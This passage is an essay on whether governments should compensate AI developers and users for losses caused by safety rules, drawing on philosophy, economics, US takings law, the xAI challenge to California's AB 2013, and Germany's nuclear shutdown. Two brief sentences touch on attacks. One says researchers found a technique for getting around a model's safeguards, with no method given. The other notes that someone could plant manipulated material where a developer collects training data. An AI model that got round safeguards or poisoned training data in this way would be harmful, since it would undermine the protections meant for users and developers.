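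The restriction was a company's choice, not a law. Companies can normally decide whom to sell to, and the organisations left out had no earlier right to use the model, much as Taurek's five strangers had no right to David's drug. Their complaint is therefore weaker than if a government had forbidden the sale. But Anthropic itself thought models like this one would make attacks more likely, so it had more reason than an ordinary seller to help the people left out. Those people also had no vote on the decision. If a government made such restrictions compulsory, it would owe the people left out published criteria for access and a way to appeal.

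## Reasons for and against compensating developers and users

A government can be right to adopt a rule and still owe something to those the rule burdens. If it adopts the 90-day rule because of the $16.5 billion total gain, it still has to decide whether to compensate the developer for its $6 billion loss and the users for their combined loss of $2.5 billion.

### Debts after justified harm

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known example of such a debt in 1978. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone thinks the hiker's actions were justified, but most also think the hiker should pay for the damage.

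Judith Jarvis Thomson explained cases like this in 1977 by distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. You infringe someone's right if you do what the right forbids, and you violate it only if you also act wrongly. In her example, a child will die without a drug that you keep in a locked box on your porch while you are away. Someone who breaks the box open to save the child infringes your right but doesn't violate it, and you should get compensation. On this view, a government may be permitted to impose a loss because the total gain is large, but those who bear the loss are still owed compensation.

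Developers may not be in the same position as the cabin's owner, because the cabin endangered nobody. If its stove had been about to set the forest on fire, a ranger who broke in and soaked the furniture would have owed the owner much less. A developer whose untested model adds to everyone's risk of death seems more like the owner of that stove. On the entitlement baseline, the rule infringes none of the developer's rights. Users have a better case for compensation, since most of them want the model for harmless purposes.

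### Nozick's principle and its limits

Robert Nozick thought the public could owe compensation even to people who create a risk. One of his examples in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* is a driver with epilepsy, who might have a seizure at the wheel but might also drive safely for life. Nozick argued that other people may protect themselves by forbidding him to drive, but only if they compensate him for the disadvantage. They might pay his taxi fares, minus what he would have spent on a car.

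The principle covers only the disadvantage a person suffers compared with other people's normal situation, which can be much less than the full loss. It also applies only to ordinary activities that matter in people's lives, so someone who wants to play Russian roulette on a stranger gets no compensation for being stopped. Nozick also thought that people can't charge for dropping a plan they made only to be paid to drop it. A developer that announces an early release to get a larger payment would therefore have no claim.

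For the 90-day rule, the principle probably requires paying only a small part of the $6 billion. Makers of medicines and aircraft also have to test their products before selling them, so a developer that waits 90 days is hardly worse off than companies in general. Most users can keep using the previous model. But the founder of a small company who is ruined by the wait has a real disadvantage.

The developer could reply that it should be compared with other software companies, which normally release products without asking anyone's permission. Nozick doesn't say precisely how to choose the comparison, and he admitted he wasn't completely comfortable using a principle whose details he hadn't worked out. The principle is most convincing for people who lose something that nearly everyone else can take for granted.

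### Michelman's test

In 1967 the legal scholar Frank Michelman proposed a test that compares the costs of paying and not paying. As Harvard's *Economic Analysis of "Takings" of Private Property* explains, the appraiser estimates three amounts:

- The *efficiency gain* is the measure's total benefits minus its total losses.
- The *settlement cost* is the cost of arranging payment, which includes measuring losses and handling claims.
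- The *demoralization cost* is the harm done when people see losses imposed without payment. It includes the distress of the losers and their sympathisers. It also includes the production lost in future because they, or others who are watching, fear the same treatment.

The compensation itself isn't a cost in this test, because it only transfers money from one party to another. A government that adopts the measure has to bear either the settlement cost or the demoralization cost, so it should pay compensation only if the settlement cost is lower. If the efficiency gain is smaller than both costs, the government should drop the measure.

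*The Political Economy of Just Compensation* (Fischel, 1996) adds the harm done by the taxes that fund compensation to Michelman's definition, which covered only the time, effort and resources needed to reach settlements. Higher taxes discourage work, as redistributive rules can. Suppose each dollar of tax causes 30 cents of this harm, and each user's claim costs $20 to handle.

| | Leading developer | 50 million users |
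|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $6bn | $2.5bn |
| Tax cost | $1.8bn | $0.75bn |
| Claims handling | negligible | $1bn |
| Settlement cost | $1.8bn | $1.75bn |

The extension matters a lot for the developer. Without the tax cost, compensating one company would cost little more than legal and accounting fees, so almost any demoralization would justify it. With the tax cost, demoralization has to exceed $1.8 billion to justify payment. Suppose AI companies invest $200 billion a year and each dollar invested produces $1.20 of value. If the uncompensated loss scares investors away, the country loses 20 cents for each dollar they don't invest. Investment would have to fall by $9 billion, or 4.5% of one year's total, for the lost value to reach $1.8 billion, which is possible but far from certain.

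Settling with users costs $35 per user. Paying them makes sense only if withholding $50 from a user does more than $35 of harm, which is hard to believe when 50 million people are waiting together. If the developer could credit their accounts automatically for $1 each, the threshold would fall to $16, which still seems high.

The tax cost also raises the levy's true cost to each non-user from $34 to $44. Claims handling adds at least $4 more, but every non-user still has a net gain of about $50. A flat charge might cause less than 30 cents of harm per dollar, because nobody can avoid it by working less, but it would be hardest on poor residents.

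The government should adopt the rule in either case, since its $16.5 billion gain is far larger than the cost of paying both groups. But if it pays both, the tests must reduce each resident's risk of death by about 5.7 in a million, rather than 4.5, for the rule to break even. A weaker rule with an efficiency gain of $1.5 billion, a settlement cost of $1.8 billion and a demoralization cost of $2 billion would pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, but Michelman would reject it because the gain is smaller than either cost.

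### Can anyone measure demoralization?

Michelman wanted appraisers to estimate how demoralized ordinary, well-informed people would be. He didn't want them to ask the losers, who probably wouldn't know how demoralized they would be and would have a reason to exaggerate.

Such estimates can easily come out high or low. Harvard quotes the legal scholar Barton Thompson on court decisions that weaken property rights. People may be less upset than if a legislature had done it, because they think judges are objective, or more upset, because they can't vote the judges out. Similarly, investors might trust a technical AI regulator because experts run it, or fear it because they can't predict what the experts will decide.

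Paying compensation can also upset people. Fischel mentions legal scholar Daniel Farber's suggestion that the settlement cost should include the distress of people who think the recipients don't deserve the money. If each of the 250 million non-users would pay $10 to avoid seeing an AI company paid for waiting, that would add $2.5 billion to the cost of paying the developer, bringing the total to $4.3 billion. The cost of demoralization would then be much less likely to exceed the settlement cost.

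Not every fall in investment is harmful, because some investments are wasteful or dangerous and the country is better off if fear of an uncompensated loss prevents them.

### Kaplow's case against paying

Louis Kaplow, who also wanted to leave redistribution to taxes, built a general argument against compensation on this objection. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is in many ways like any other business uncertainty. A company usually gets no compensation if customers lose interest in its product, and Kaplow saw little reason to treat a change in the law differently.

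*Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) explains the argument by comparing legal changes to floods. People who expect the government to pay for flood damage will build too much on land that floods. Similarly, companies that expect compensation for a ban will invest too much in products that may prove harmful.

Suppose a developer can build one of two models, and the government might ban either after testing it.

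| | Riskier model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building it | $10bn | $10bn |
| Revenue if the government allows it | $13bn | $11.5bn |
| Chance of a ban | 40% | 5% |
| Expected profit without compensation | −$2.2bn | +$0.9bn |
| Expected profit if the government refunds the cost after a ban | +$1.8bn | +$1.4bn |

Compensation leads the developer to build the riskier model instead of the safer one, and taxpayers then have a 40% chance of paying $10 billion for a model that nobody can use.

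Compensation for a delay can have a similar effect. Suppose the 90-day rule let a developer release its model as soon as it passed the tests. A developer that bears its own losses would gain about $67 million for each day saved. A fully compensated developer would gain nothing from finishing early, so it would have less reason to build a model that passes quickly.

Kaplow would sometimes go further and make a new rule retroactive. If a product was harmful from the start but the regulator didn't know, he thinks the producer should also pay for the harm it did before the rule existed. Companies that expect this have a reason to look for hidden dangers themselves. If a product becomes harmful only because circumstances change, the producer should be responsible only from then on. An AI developer could therefore be liable for past harm from a flaw its model always had, but if a new hacking technique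 made the model dangerous, the developer would be liable only for harm after the technique appeared.

### Who can bear an unpaid loss

Kaplow's approach leaves people exposed to large losses, but he argues that they can insure themselves or spread their investments. Insurance doesn't have to encourage recklessness, because an insurer can charge more for a riskier project. Large companies often have many shareholders, each of whom bears only a small part of any loss.

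This works fairly well for a leading developer owned by pension funds, but less well for a founder with all her savings in one company. Private insurance against changes in the law is also hard to find. Masur and Nash (2010) treat this scarcity as a market failure, and one explanation they consider is moral hazard, meaning that insured people have less reason to avoid a loss. Because private insurance is scarce, some economists accept compensation as a kind of compulsory state insurance. Kaplow prefers compulsory insurance with premiums that reflect the risk, so that the people who create the risk still pay for it.

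Adler, summarising the argument in *Legal Transitions*, points out that it also depends on the new rule being a good one. If a government bans a useful product by mistake, the fear of such bans discourages useful investment. Kaplow replies that the effect on investment will usually be good on average if governments are right more often than not.

He takes the possibility of abuse more seriously, especially when a government singles out one person or a small group. Having to pay can discourage officials from imposing losses carelessly. In an example from Fischel, South Carolina forbade an owner to build on two beachfront plots, arguing that this would harm the public. After a court case, the state had to buy the plots, and it then sold them to a developer to build on. It turned down $315,000 from a neighbour who wanted to keep one of them empty, because this was about 20% below the asking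 price.

But officials don't personally receive the benefits of a rule either. An agency that had to pay the developer $6 billion from its budget, and got none of the $30 billion in safety benefits, might reject the 90-day rule even though it is worth having. A duty to pay is therefore a useful check on a government that regulates too readily, but it makes things worse if the government already regulates too little.

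### Paying cash or granting exemptions

Governments often protect existing businesses by exempting them from a new rule instead of paying them. Kaplow argues that cash is usually less harmful, because an exempt company can keep doing what the rule is meant to stop. Exempting the leading developer's finished model would save it $6 billion, but the country would lose the whole $16.5 billion gain. If the developer were paid in cash instead, the country would lose only the $1.8 billion tax cost.

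Kaplow also thinks anyone who wants to compensate the losers should consider taxing the winners. In an earlier version of the example, rival companies earned $4 billion from customers who switched to them during the wait. If the government taxed away all of that, the levy could fall from $34 to $18 per non-user before any tax or handling costs. But rivals would then have less reason to prepare for such a rule by making their own models safe in advance.

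### Developers who warned about their own products

The argument against compensation is especially strong when a developer knew that its product might be dangerous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei's proposal for a waiting period and the warning to investors in Anthropic's share prospectus came later. These companies therefore have little basis for claiming that a safety rule was unexpected.

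Investors who bought shares after such warnings may also have received a discount. Suppose a share is worth $100 without the rule and $80 with it, and investors see a 50% chance that the rule will pass. The share will then sell for about $90. If the government pays shareholders $20 per share when the rule passes, someone who bought at $90 ends up with $100. Michelman made a similar point about people who buy scenic land while the public is discussing a ban on building there.

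However, a company shouldn't lose compensation just because it warned of a risk. Otherwise companies would learn to keep quiet about risks, and one that hid a danger would get more money than a rival that disclosed it. It would be better to base compensation on what any competent developer should have known when it made the investment. An honest company and a silent one would then have equally weak claims. A company that publishes evidence of a danger nobody else had noticed might even deserve a reward, though not a payment for having created the danger.

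A developer's warning is also weak evidence of what its users deserve. A small business that relied on the release date when it signed a contract may not have known that a delay was likely.

### What makes a claim stronger or weaker

A claim to compensation is usually stronger when few people bear the burden. In Fischel's example, if nearly every property owner has to avoid producing smoke, compensating them all would require very high taxes, and few of them feel badly treated. If only a handful have to stop, compensating them is cheap, and each of them will ask why others can still produce it.

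Fischel finds some evidence for this in the history of the American military draft. The number of men drafted rose from about 100,000 a year in the decade before 1965 to about 300,000 a year in the late 1960s. A larger draft should have been easier to defend on ordinary economic grounds, because paying enough volunteers would have required higher taxes, yet opposition grew. Fischel argues that this was because draftees were risking their lives for low pay while others had good civilian jobs, many people doubted the benefits of the Vietnam War, and draftees under 21 couldn't vote until 1971. People accepted the draft much more readily in the Second World War, when more than 70% of American men born between 1922 and 1927 served. One war can't prove the theory, particularly as people also opposed the Vietnam War for other reasons.

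A rule that burdens only a few AI companies may still treat everyone who creates the danger alike, because only a few companies build the most powerful models. Comparing a developer with others who do the same thing is therefore more useful than counting the losers. When a rule delays the leading developer, its claim to compensation is fairly strong if equally capable rivals are exempt and much weaker if they have to wait too. The leading developer also has more influence over lawmakers than most others who lose from such rules, so it can often win concessions before a rule passes.

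A claim to compensation is stronger when the loss is heavy, especially if it takes away someone's livelihood, and when the loss comes without notice. Michelman thought that a brickmaker who set up in open country had a good claim if a city later grew around the brickyard and closed it. Someone who opens a brickyard next to existing houses has a much weaker claim. A claim is also weaker if the loser shares in the benefit, which already makes up for part of the loss.

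| | Leading developer | Small company ruined by the wait | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others in the same position | Rivals, if the rule covers them | Few | 50 million people |
| Loss | $6bn, mostly spread among shareholders | The founder's livelihood | $50 each after counting safety |
| Notice | Years of public warnings | Perhaps little | Little |
| Share in the benefit | Less risk of an accident that scares customers away | $100 of safety for the founder | $100 of safety each |
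| Claim | Weak if rivals also have to wait | Strong | Weak |

A developer's claim to compensation may be even weaker if, as Bostrom and colleagues' Risk Compensation Principle suggests, the developer owes the public for the risk that remains after testing. Whether a constitution still requires paying the developer is a separate, legal question.

Michelman also considered whether withholding compensation is fair. He asked whether a patient and reasonable loser could see that a general practice of not paying in such cases would be less risky for people like them in the long run than a practice of paying. The ruined founder probably couldn't accept this, but ordinary users probably could, because handling millions of small claims might make the government give up safety rules that benefit them.

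Paying founders like her would also be cheap. If the wait ruined 100 of them and each lost $1 million, full compensation would cost taxpayers $100 million. Raising that money would cause $30 million of tax harm, less than 2% of the tax harm from paying the leading developer. A limit of $1 million per person would keep the payments from becoming a general guarantee for investors in risky models.

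## Compensation in law and in practice

The law may require a government to compensate a developer even when fairness does not, and people with a strong moral claim to compensation sometimes have no legal right to it. In the United States, the main rule is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. AI safety measures usually restrict how a company may use its property rather than seize it, so courts have to decide whether a restriction goes so far that it amounts to a taking.

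### When a restriction counts as a taking

According to Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, courts first ask whether the rule removes every economically beneficial use of the property. If it does, the government usually has to pay, however good its reasons. The Supreme Court adopted this "total wipeout" rule in 1992, in the South Carolina case about the two beachfront plots.

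If some value remains, the court weighs how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the "character" of the government's action, which roughly means how much it resembles an ordinary seizure. Musser remarks that the meaning of "character" is often mysterious. Lawyers call the three considerations the *Penn Central* factors, after a 1978 case in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal lost its challenge to New York's refusal to let it build an office tower on top of the terminal.

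By these standards, the developer would probably get nothing for a 90-day wait. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as a total loss of the land's value, partly because the land would recover its value when the halt ended. Under *Penn Central*, the developer could show a loss of $6 billion, a fifth of the $30 billion it would have earned. Owners who lost a much larger share have still lost in court. In 1915 the Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard, although this cut the land's value from about $800,000 to $60,000. The owner had set up before the city grew out to his land, like the brickmaker who Michelman thought had a good claim. After years of public warnings about AI, investors could also hardly call a safety rule unexpected.

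The founder ruined by the wait would do even worse in court, because the rule delays somebody else's product and doesn't restrict her own property. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output, and a customer who had contracted to buy some of that steel at a low price sued for the lost bargain. The Supreme Court awarded the customer nothing. American law therefore offers the least to the person with the strongest claim in fairness, and a legislature that wants to help her has to write the payment into the statute.

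A legislature can also reduce disputes by defining in advance what a developer is entitled to. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise anyone designing a licensing system for AI models to define what a laboratory is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They are discussing due process, the right to a fair procedure, but the same definition would help set the entitlement baseline for a takings claim.

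Some takings need no payment. Musser mentions property taken in an emergency, and the greater freedom states have when they protect public health. In 1941 the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court later held that the owners had no right to payment for them. In 1887 it held that Kansas didn't have to compensate a brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. Musser thinks a government could arguably extend these exceptions to a duty to disclose safety tests, but no court has settled the point. A dangerous flaw in a particular model would fit the emergency exception much better than a general fear of future models.

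### Why disclosure is more exposed than delay

A duty to disclose information is more likely to count as a taking than a duty to postpone a release, even though disclosure usually costs a company far less. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. Once it is made public, the owner permanently loses all property in it.

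In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Pesticide makers had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which then used one company's data when it considered competitors' products. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed that such data would be kept secret, and the Court held that breaking this guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because the statute then openly allowed the EPA to use the data and the company knew the terms when it submitted them.

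AI companies depend on trade secrets more than most companies do. Copyright requires a human author, but a model's weights (the numbers it runs on) come from a mathematical training process, so copyright may not protect them. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, which rules out many new algorithms. According to Musser, much of the progress in AI comes from better data selection, larger computations and technical know-how, which often only secrecy protects. Outsiders can also learn a lot from small disclosures. For example, someone who knows roughly how a company collects its data can plant manipulated material where the company will find it.

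*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the only case in which a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. Two of the three judges who wrote opinions found a taking, but for different reasons. One treated disclosure as destroying the secrets' entire value, while the other relied on the *Penn Central* factors. The law's public-health purpose didn't save it, even though it concerned cigarettes, so AI regulators shouldn't count on a public-health exception.

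### xAI against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include who owns the data, how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released since 2022.

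Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before that date. It published a limited summary the next day, but argued that the state might demand more. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to suspend the law during the case. It said the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets were trade secrets, and that publishing them would be a total taking because the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret.

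The company also argued that it would win on each of the *Penn Central* factors. It said competitors could use the summary to copy its models. It had begun investing in early 2023, a year before lawmakers introduced the bill, and expected its secrets to stay legally protected. It also said rivals would benefit most, because consumers care how well a model works and can't judge that from the size of a dataset. California had provided no way to claim compensation, so xAI argued that the state couldn't enforce the law against it.

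*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026), written before the court ruled, gives good reasons to doubt much of this. A company with a new method of filtering data can say that it filters its data without revealing the method. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. States have long required companies to disclose information such as the chemicals in cleaning products, so a new industry has no settled expectation of avoiding disclosure rules. Hattingh also argues that outsiders can use the information, for instance to check whether a model had already seen the questions on a test that consumers rely on. But he accepts that disclosure to a regulator might serve some of these purposes without revealing anything to competitors.

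On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that xAI had a right to sue, because it faced a credible risk of enforcement, and that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But the complaint was mostly general, and xAI hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He did not have to decide whether the law would amount to a taking.

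It is reasonable to require a company to describe the secrets it wants protected, because otherwise any company could call its whole business a secret. Courts can read such evidence in private, so describing a secret need not expose it. The judge left xAI free to bring better evidence later.

The company's claim that the state was forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, did slightly better. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win, but thought it more likely to lose, mainly because the law gives customers information about a product they might buy.

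xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The judges heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that they seemed sceptical of the company and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

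The speech claim could matter more than the takings claim for AI safety. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling on speech could endanger nearly every disclosure law, including SB 53, California's law on the safety practices of the largest AI developers. A ruling on trade secrets could invalidate AB 2013 but would probably threaten the other laws less. Hattingh notes that SB 53 lets companies withhold trade secrets, which makes the law easier to defend in court but also gives companies a reason to label more information secret.

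### How a way to claim payment can save a statute

The Takings Clause allows the government to take property only if it pays for it. If a company can claim the value of its secret afterwards, a judge has little reason to block the law beforehand, because the company will get the payment the Constitution requires. If the company has no way to claim, blocking the law may be the only remedy.

Musser shows the difference with the two cases above. Massachusetts gave the tobacco companies no way to claim payment, and the court struck down the whole statute. The pesticide law sent disputes over the data's value to an arbitrator, and the Supreme Court told Monsanto to use that procedure before claiming an uncompensated taking. Judges are also less likely to second-guess an amount that an arbitrator has set.

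Suppose a law that makes 20 AI developers publish their safety tests is worth $300 million to the public but destroys one developer's $40 million secret. If that developer has no procedure for claiming compensation, it could ask a court to strike down the law, and the public would lose the $300 million benefit if the challenge succeeded. A claims procedure would let the state pay the developer $40 million and keep the law. The other 19 developers would receive no compensation because they had no loss. It is best to value the secret before publication, because publication can't be reversed if the secret turns out to be worth more than the law's benefit, say $400 million.

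An AI licensing law could also say from the start that the regulator may publish what companies submit. A company would then have weaker grounds for complaint if its data were published, as Monsanto had for the data it submitted later. Some legal scholars doubt that a government may demand such a concession in exchange for a licence. Musser also suggests replacing some disclosure duties with standards for how a model must perform, which a company can meet without revealing its methods. Giving companies a way to claim payment is probably the most dependable of these protections, though it would not resolve a free-speech claim.

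### Senator Sanders's plan to take half the stock

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies through what he described as a one-time tax. He argued that the companies had built AI from humanity's books, art, research and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so humanity should share in the wealth.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* replies that this would be a taking even if Sanders calls it a tax, because otherwise a government could take anything by calling it a tax. Stock is private property, and taking half of it is no more lawful than taking half of someone's house. The Supreme Court has required payment for much less, such as when New York made a landlord give up a small piece of a roof for a cable box. An ordinary tax takes part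 of a company's income, while this one would also give the government a say in running the company, which Sanders wants.

The legal argument seems right, at least for a plan that hands over the shares themselves. The clause would still allow the government to buy them. If the companies were worth $1 trillion, the public would pay about $500 billion for half of the stock and own shares worth roughly that much. The public would gain control but hardly any wealth, so a lawful purchase would defeat the purpose Sanders emphasises.

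The post also objects that almost everyone builds on other people's knowledge, so his reasoning would justify confiscating nearly any property. It recommends lawsuits for authors whose work the companies copied illegally. That is a good remedy for those authors, but it gives nothing to people who share the danger and haven't written anything. A tax on AI profits could pay them something, in line with Bostrom and colleagues' principle of compensating people for risk, and would be much easier to defend in court than taking the companies' stock.

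### Two models withdrawn for eighteen days

The US government imposed a sudden loss on an AI company in June 2026 and doesn't appear to have compensated anyone for it. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

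The order came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Under American rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the person is in the United States. In a letter, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for any such access. The department cited national security but, according to the company, gave no details of the concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government hadn't made the order public. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

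The government was apparently responding to a technique that Amazon researchers had found for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

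Anthropic lost sales, and its customers lost access to tools that some of them had just paid for. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report on customers trying to get their money back, says the company offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June. Some American customers said they had received nothing. Europeans did better because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel many digital purchases without giving a reason.

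Anthropic, which had itself lost from the order, paid those refunds, and there is no public sign that it asked the government for compensation. There are no public figures for its lost revenue or for what the interruption cost businesses that relied on the models, so outsiders cannot say whether the order would pass the Kaldor–Hicks test.

A takings claim would probably have failed. The models kept most of their value, the interruption was short, and companies that sell advanced technology abroad know about export controls. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to compensate an importer after the government withdrew its permits to bring in certain rifles, because the company had no property right to trade that depended on official permission. Anthropic's claim in fairness was stronger. If weaker models really could find the same flaws, the government singled out one company for a danger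 that its competitors' products also created. A short deadline for stating reasons and a fund for customers would have answered much of the complaint without delaying the order. (Paying foreign governments for their citizens' losses would be a matter for a treaty.)

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations is a much better documented case of a government compensating companies for a safety decision, and it shows how long compensation can take.

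A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each German nuclear power station could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years, and let companies transfer these allowances between stations. In late 2010 a new government extended the stations' lives by an average of 12 years. A few months later an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The German government ordered the oldest stations to shut for three months, and in the summer of 2011 parliament cancelled the extension and set a closing date for every station. Eight stations never reopened, and the rest were to close in stages by the end of 2022.

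The power companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it in December 2016. The court ruled that the closures were not an expropriation, which in German law requires the state to acquire the property for itself or someone else. Parliament had only limited how the owners could use their plants. The court also ruled that parliament was free to respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new defect in German reactors. For AI, the equivalent would be a government tightening its rules after a disaster abroad without first proving that its own companies' models had the same flaw.

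But even a limit on use can require payment if it burdens some owners too heavily, and the court found two such burdens. RWE and Vattenfall couldn't use up their 2002 amounts in their own stations before the closing dates, while their competitors roughly could. Some companies had also spent money on their stations between the vote for the extension in October 2010 and the shutdown order in March 2011, because the government had just told them the stations could run for longer. The court required no payment for the extra years themselves, which the companies had received through a political decision and hadn't earned.

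The judges gave parliament until mid-2018 to fix the law. The new version required companies to try to sell their unused amounts to competitors first, and allowed them to claim payment for whatever remained after 2022. Vattenfall complained again, and in autumn 2020 the court held that this version had never taken effect, because it depended on a European Commission decision that never came in the required form. The judges also found the duty to sell unreasonable, since companies had to accept a price without knowing what compensation they would get if they refused.

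In March 2021 the government and the companies settled everything for about €2.43 billion, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour of unusable electricity.

| Loss | Result |
|---|---|
| Electricity allowed in 2002 that the owner could no longer produce | €1,425m to Vattenfall and most of the €880m paid to RWE |
| Money spent in reliance on the 2010 extension | €80m to EnBW, €42.5m to E.ON and a small part of RWE's €880m |
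| Profits expected from the extension itself | Nothing |
| The three-month shutdown in 2011 | Courts rejected claims by EnBW and E.ON |

Before the 2016 ruling, press reports had put the companies' claims at about €19 billion, nearly eight times the final sum. E.ON alone had cited more than €8 billion. Swedish state-owned Vattenfall had separately sought about €4.7 billion from an international tribunal and dropped that case as part of the settlement. The claims over the three-month shutdown failed in 2016 because neither claimant had challenged the order in court when it was issued. An AI developer that obeys an emergency order without challenging it in court could lose its claim in the same way.

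Nearly ten years passed between the 2011 law and the settlement, mostly because parliament failed to write any payment rules at the time. Unlike the large power companies, a small AI company that needed the money to replace its main product could not survive such a delay. The closures went ahead in the meantime, and the last three stations shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

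The final German rules are a sensible template for AI. Suppose a government announces that a type of model will be legal for five years, then bans it a year later. A developer has spent $10 billion on such models, including $400 million after the announcement. The German approach would refund roughly the $400 million. That answers part of Kaplow's objection to compensation, because a company can't get a refund merely for betting on a risky product unless the government first encouraged the investment. The approach also gives governments a reason not to make promises about AI that they may soon have to break.

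The people who lost most may have received nothing. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures cost Germany about $12 billion a year, mainly because coal replaced much of the nuclear power and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Their figure depends on a model of what would have happened without the closures, and it is hard to set a value on the nuclear accidents that the closures may have prevented. The companies could sue over a loss shown in their accounts, but the people who breathed the polluted air couldn't tell which of them it had harmed.

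### Cash, time, exemptions and computing power

Germany paid cash, but a government can also phase a rule in, exempt small companies, or provide something useful in return. Governments often find these options easier because they don't appear in the budget as a payment to industry. As Kaplow argued, exemptions can leave the public worse off than cash payments would. Phase-ins can do the same.

Suppose the leading developer releases a model every year, and the government phases in the 90-day rule by requiring a 30-day wait for the first release, 60 days for the second and 90 from then on. If the developer loses the same amount each day it waits, the phase-in saves it $4 billion on the first release and $2 billion on the second. The country gives up some safety in exchange, and how much depends on how quickly the tests find problems.

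| How the government gives the developer $6bn of relief | Net loss to the country |
|---|---|
| Cash, if each dollar of tax does 30 cents of harm | $1.8bn |
| Phase-in, if each day of testing is equally useful | $16.5bn |
| Phase-in, if 30 days bring half the benefit and 60 days five-sixths | $6.5bn |

These losses already take into account what users and the developer save from shorter waits. Phasing in a rule makes more sense if companies need time to hire testers or build laboratories, because the full rule would then cost more at first and achieve less. But people also use the extra time to ask for further delay. The EU had already staged the AI Act's timetable, and it still postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months. The Act also gives general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, which gives them a temporary advantage over newer models.

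Relief for small companies is common in AI law. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks a fine of at most €600,000 for such a breach. California's SB 53 puts its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, only on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of such models still have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents. This is better than exempting them altogether, because a developer's low revenue does not make its model less dangerous.

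A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. If the heavier duties cost $3 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs $15 million more revenue to cover them. Companies may come to treat the relief as a right and lobby against its removal. An end date helps, but only if legislators don't keep extending it. Raising the duties gradually with revenue, or with the model's capabilities, avoids the sudden jump in costs.

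Cash compensation encourages people to exaggerate their losses, as the German figures suggest. A government can limit this by paying against invoices or at a fixed rate, and by refusing to cover profits that claimants only hoped to earn. For small businesses that a long wait would ruin, a quick payment of a slightly wrong amount would usually be better than an exact payment ten years later. A capped payment within 60 days, with a right to ask for more, might be enough.

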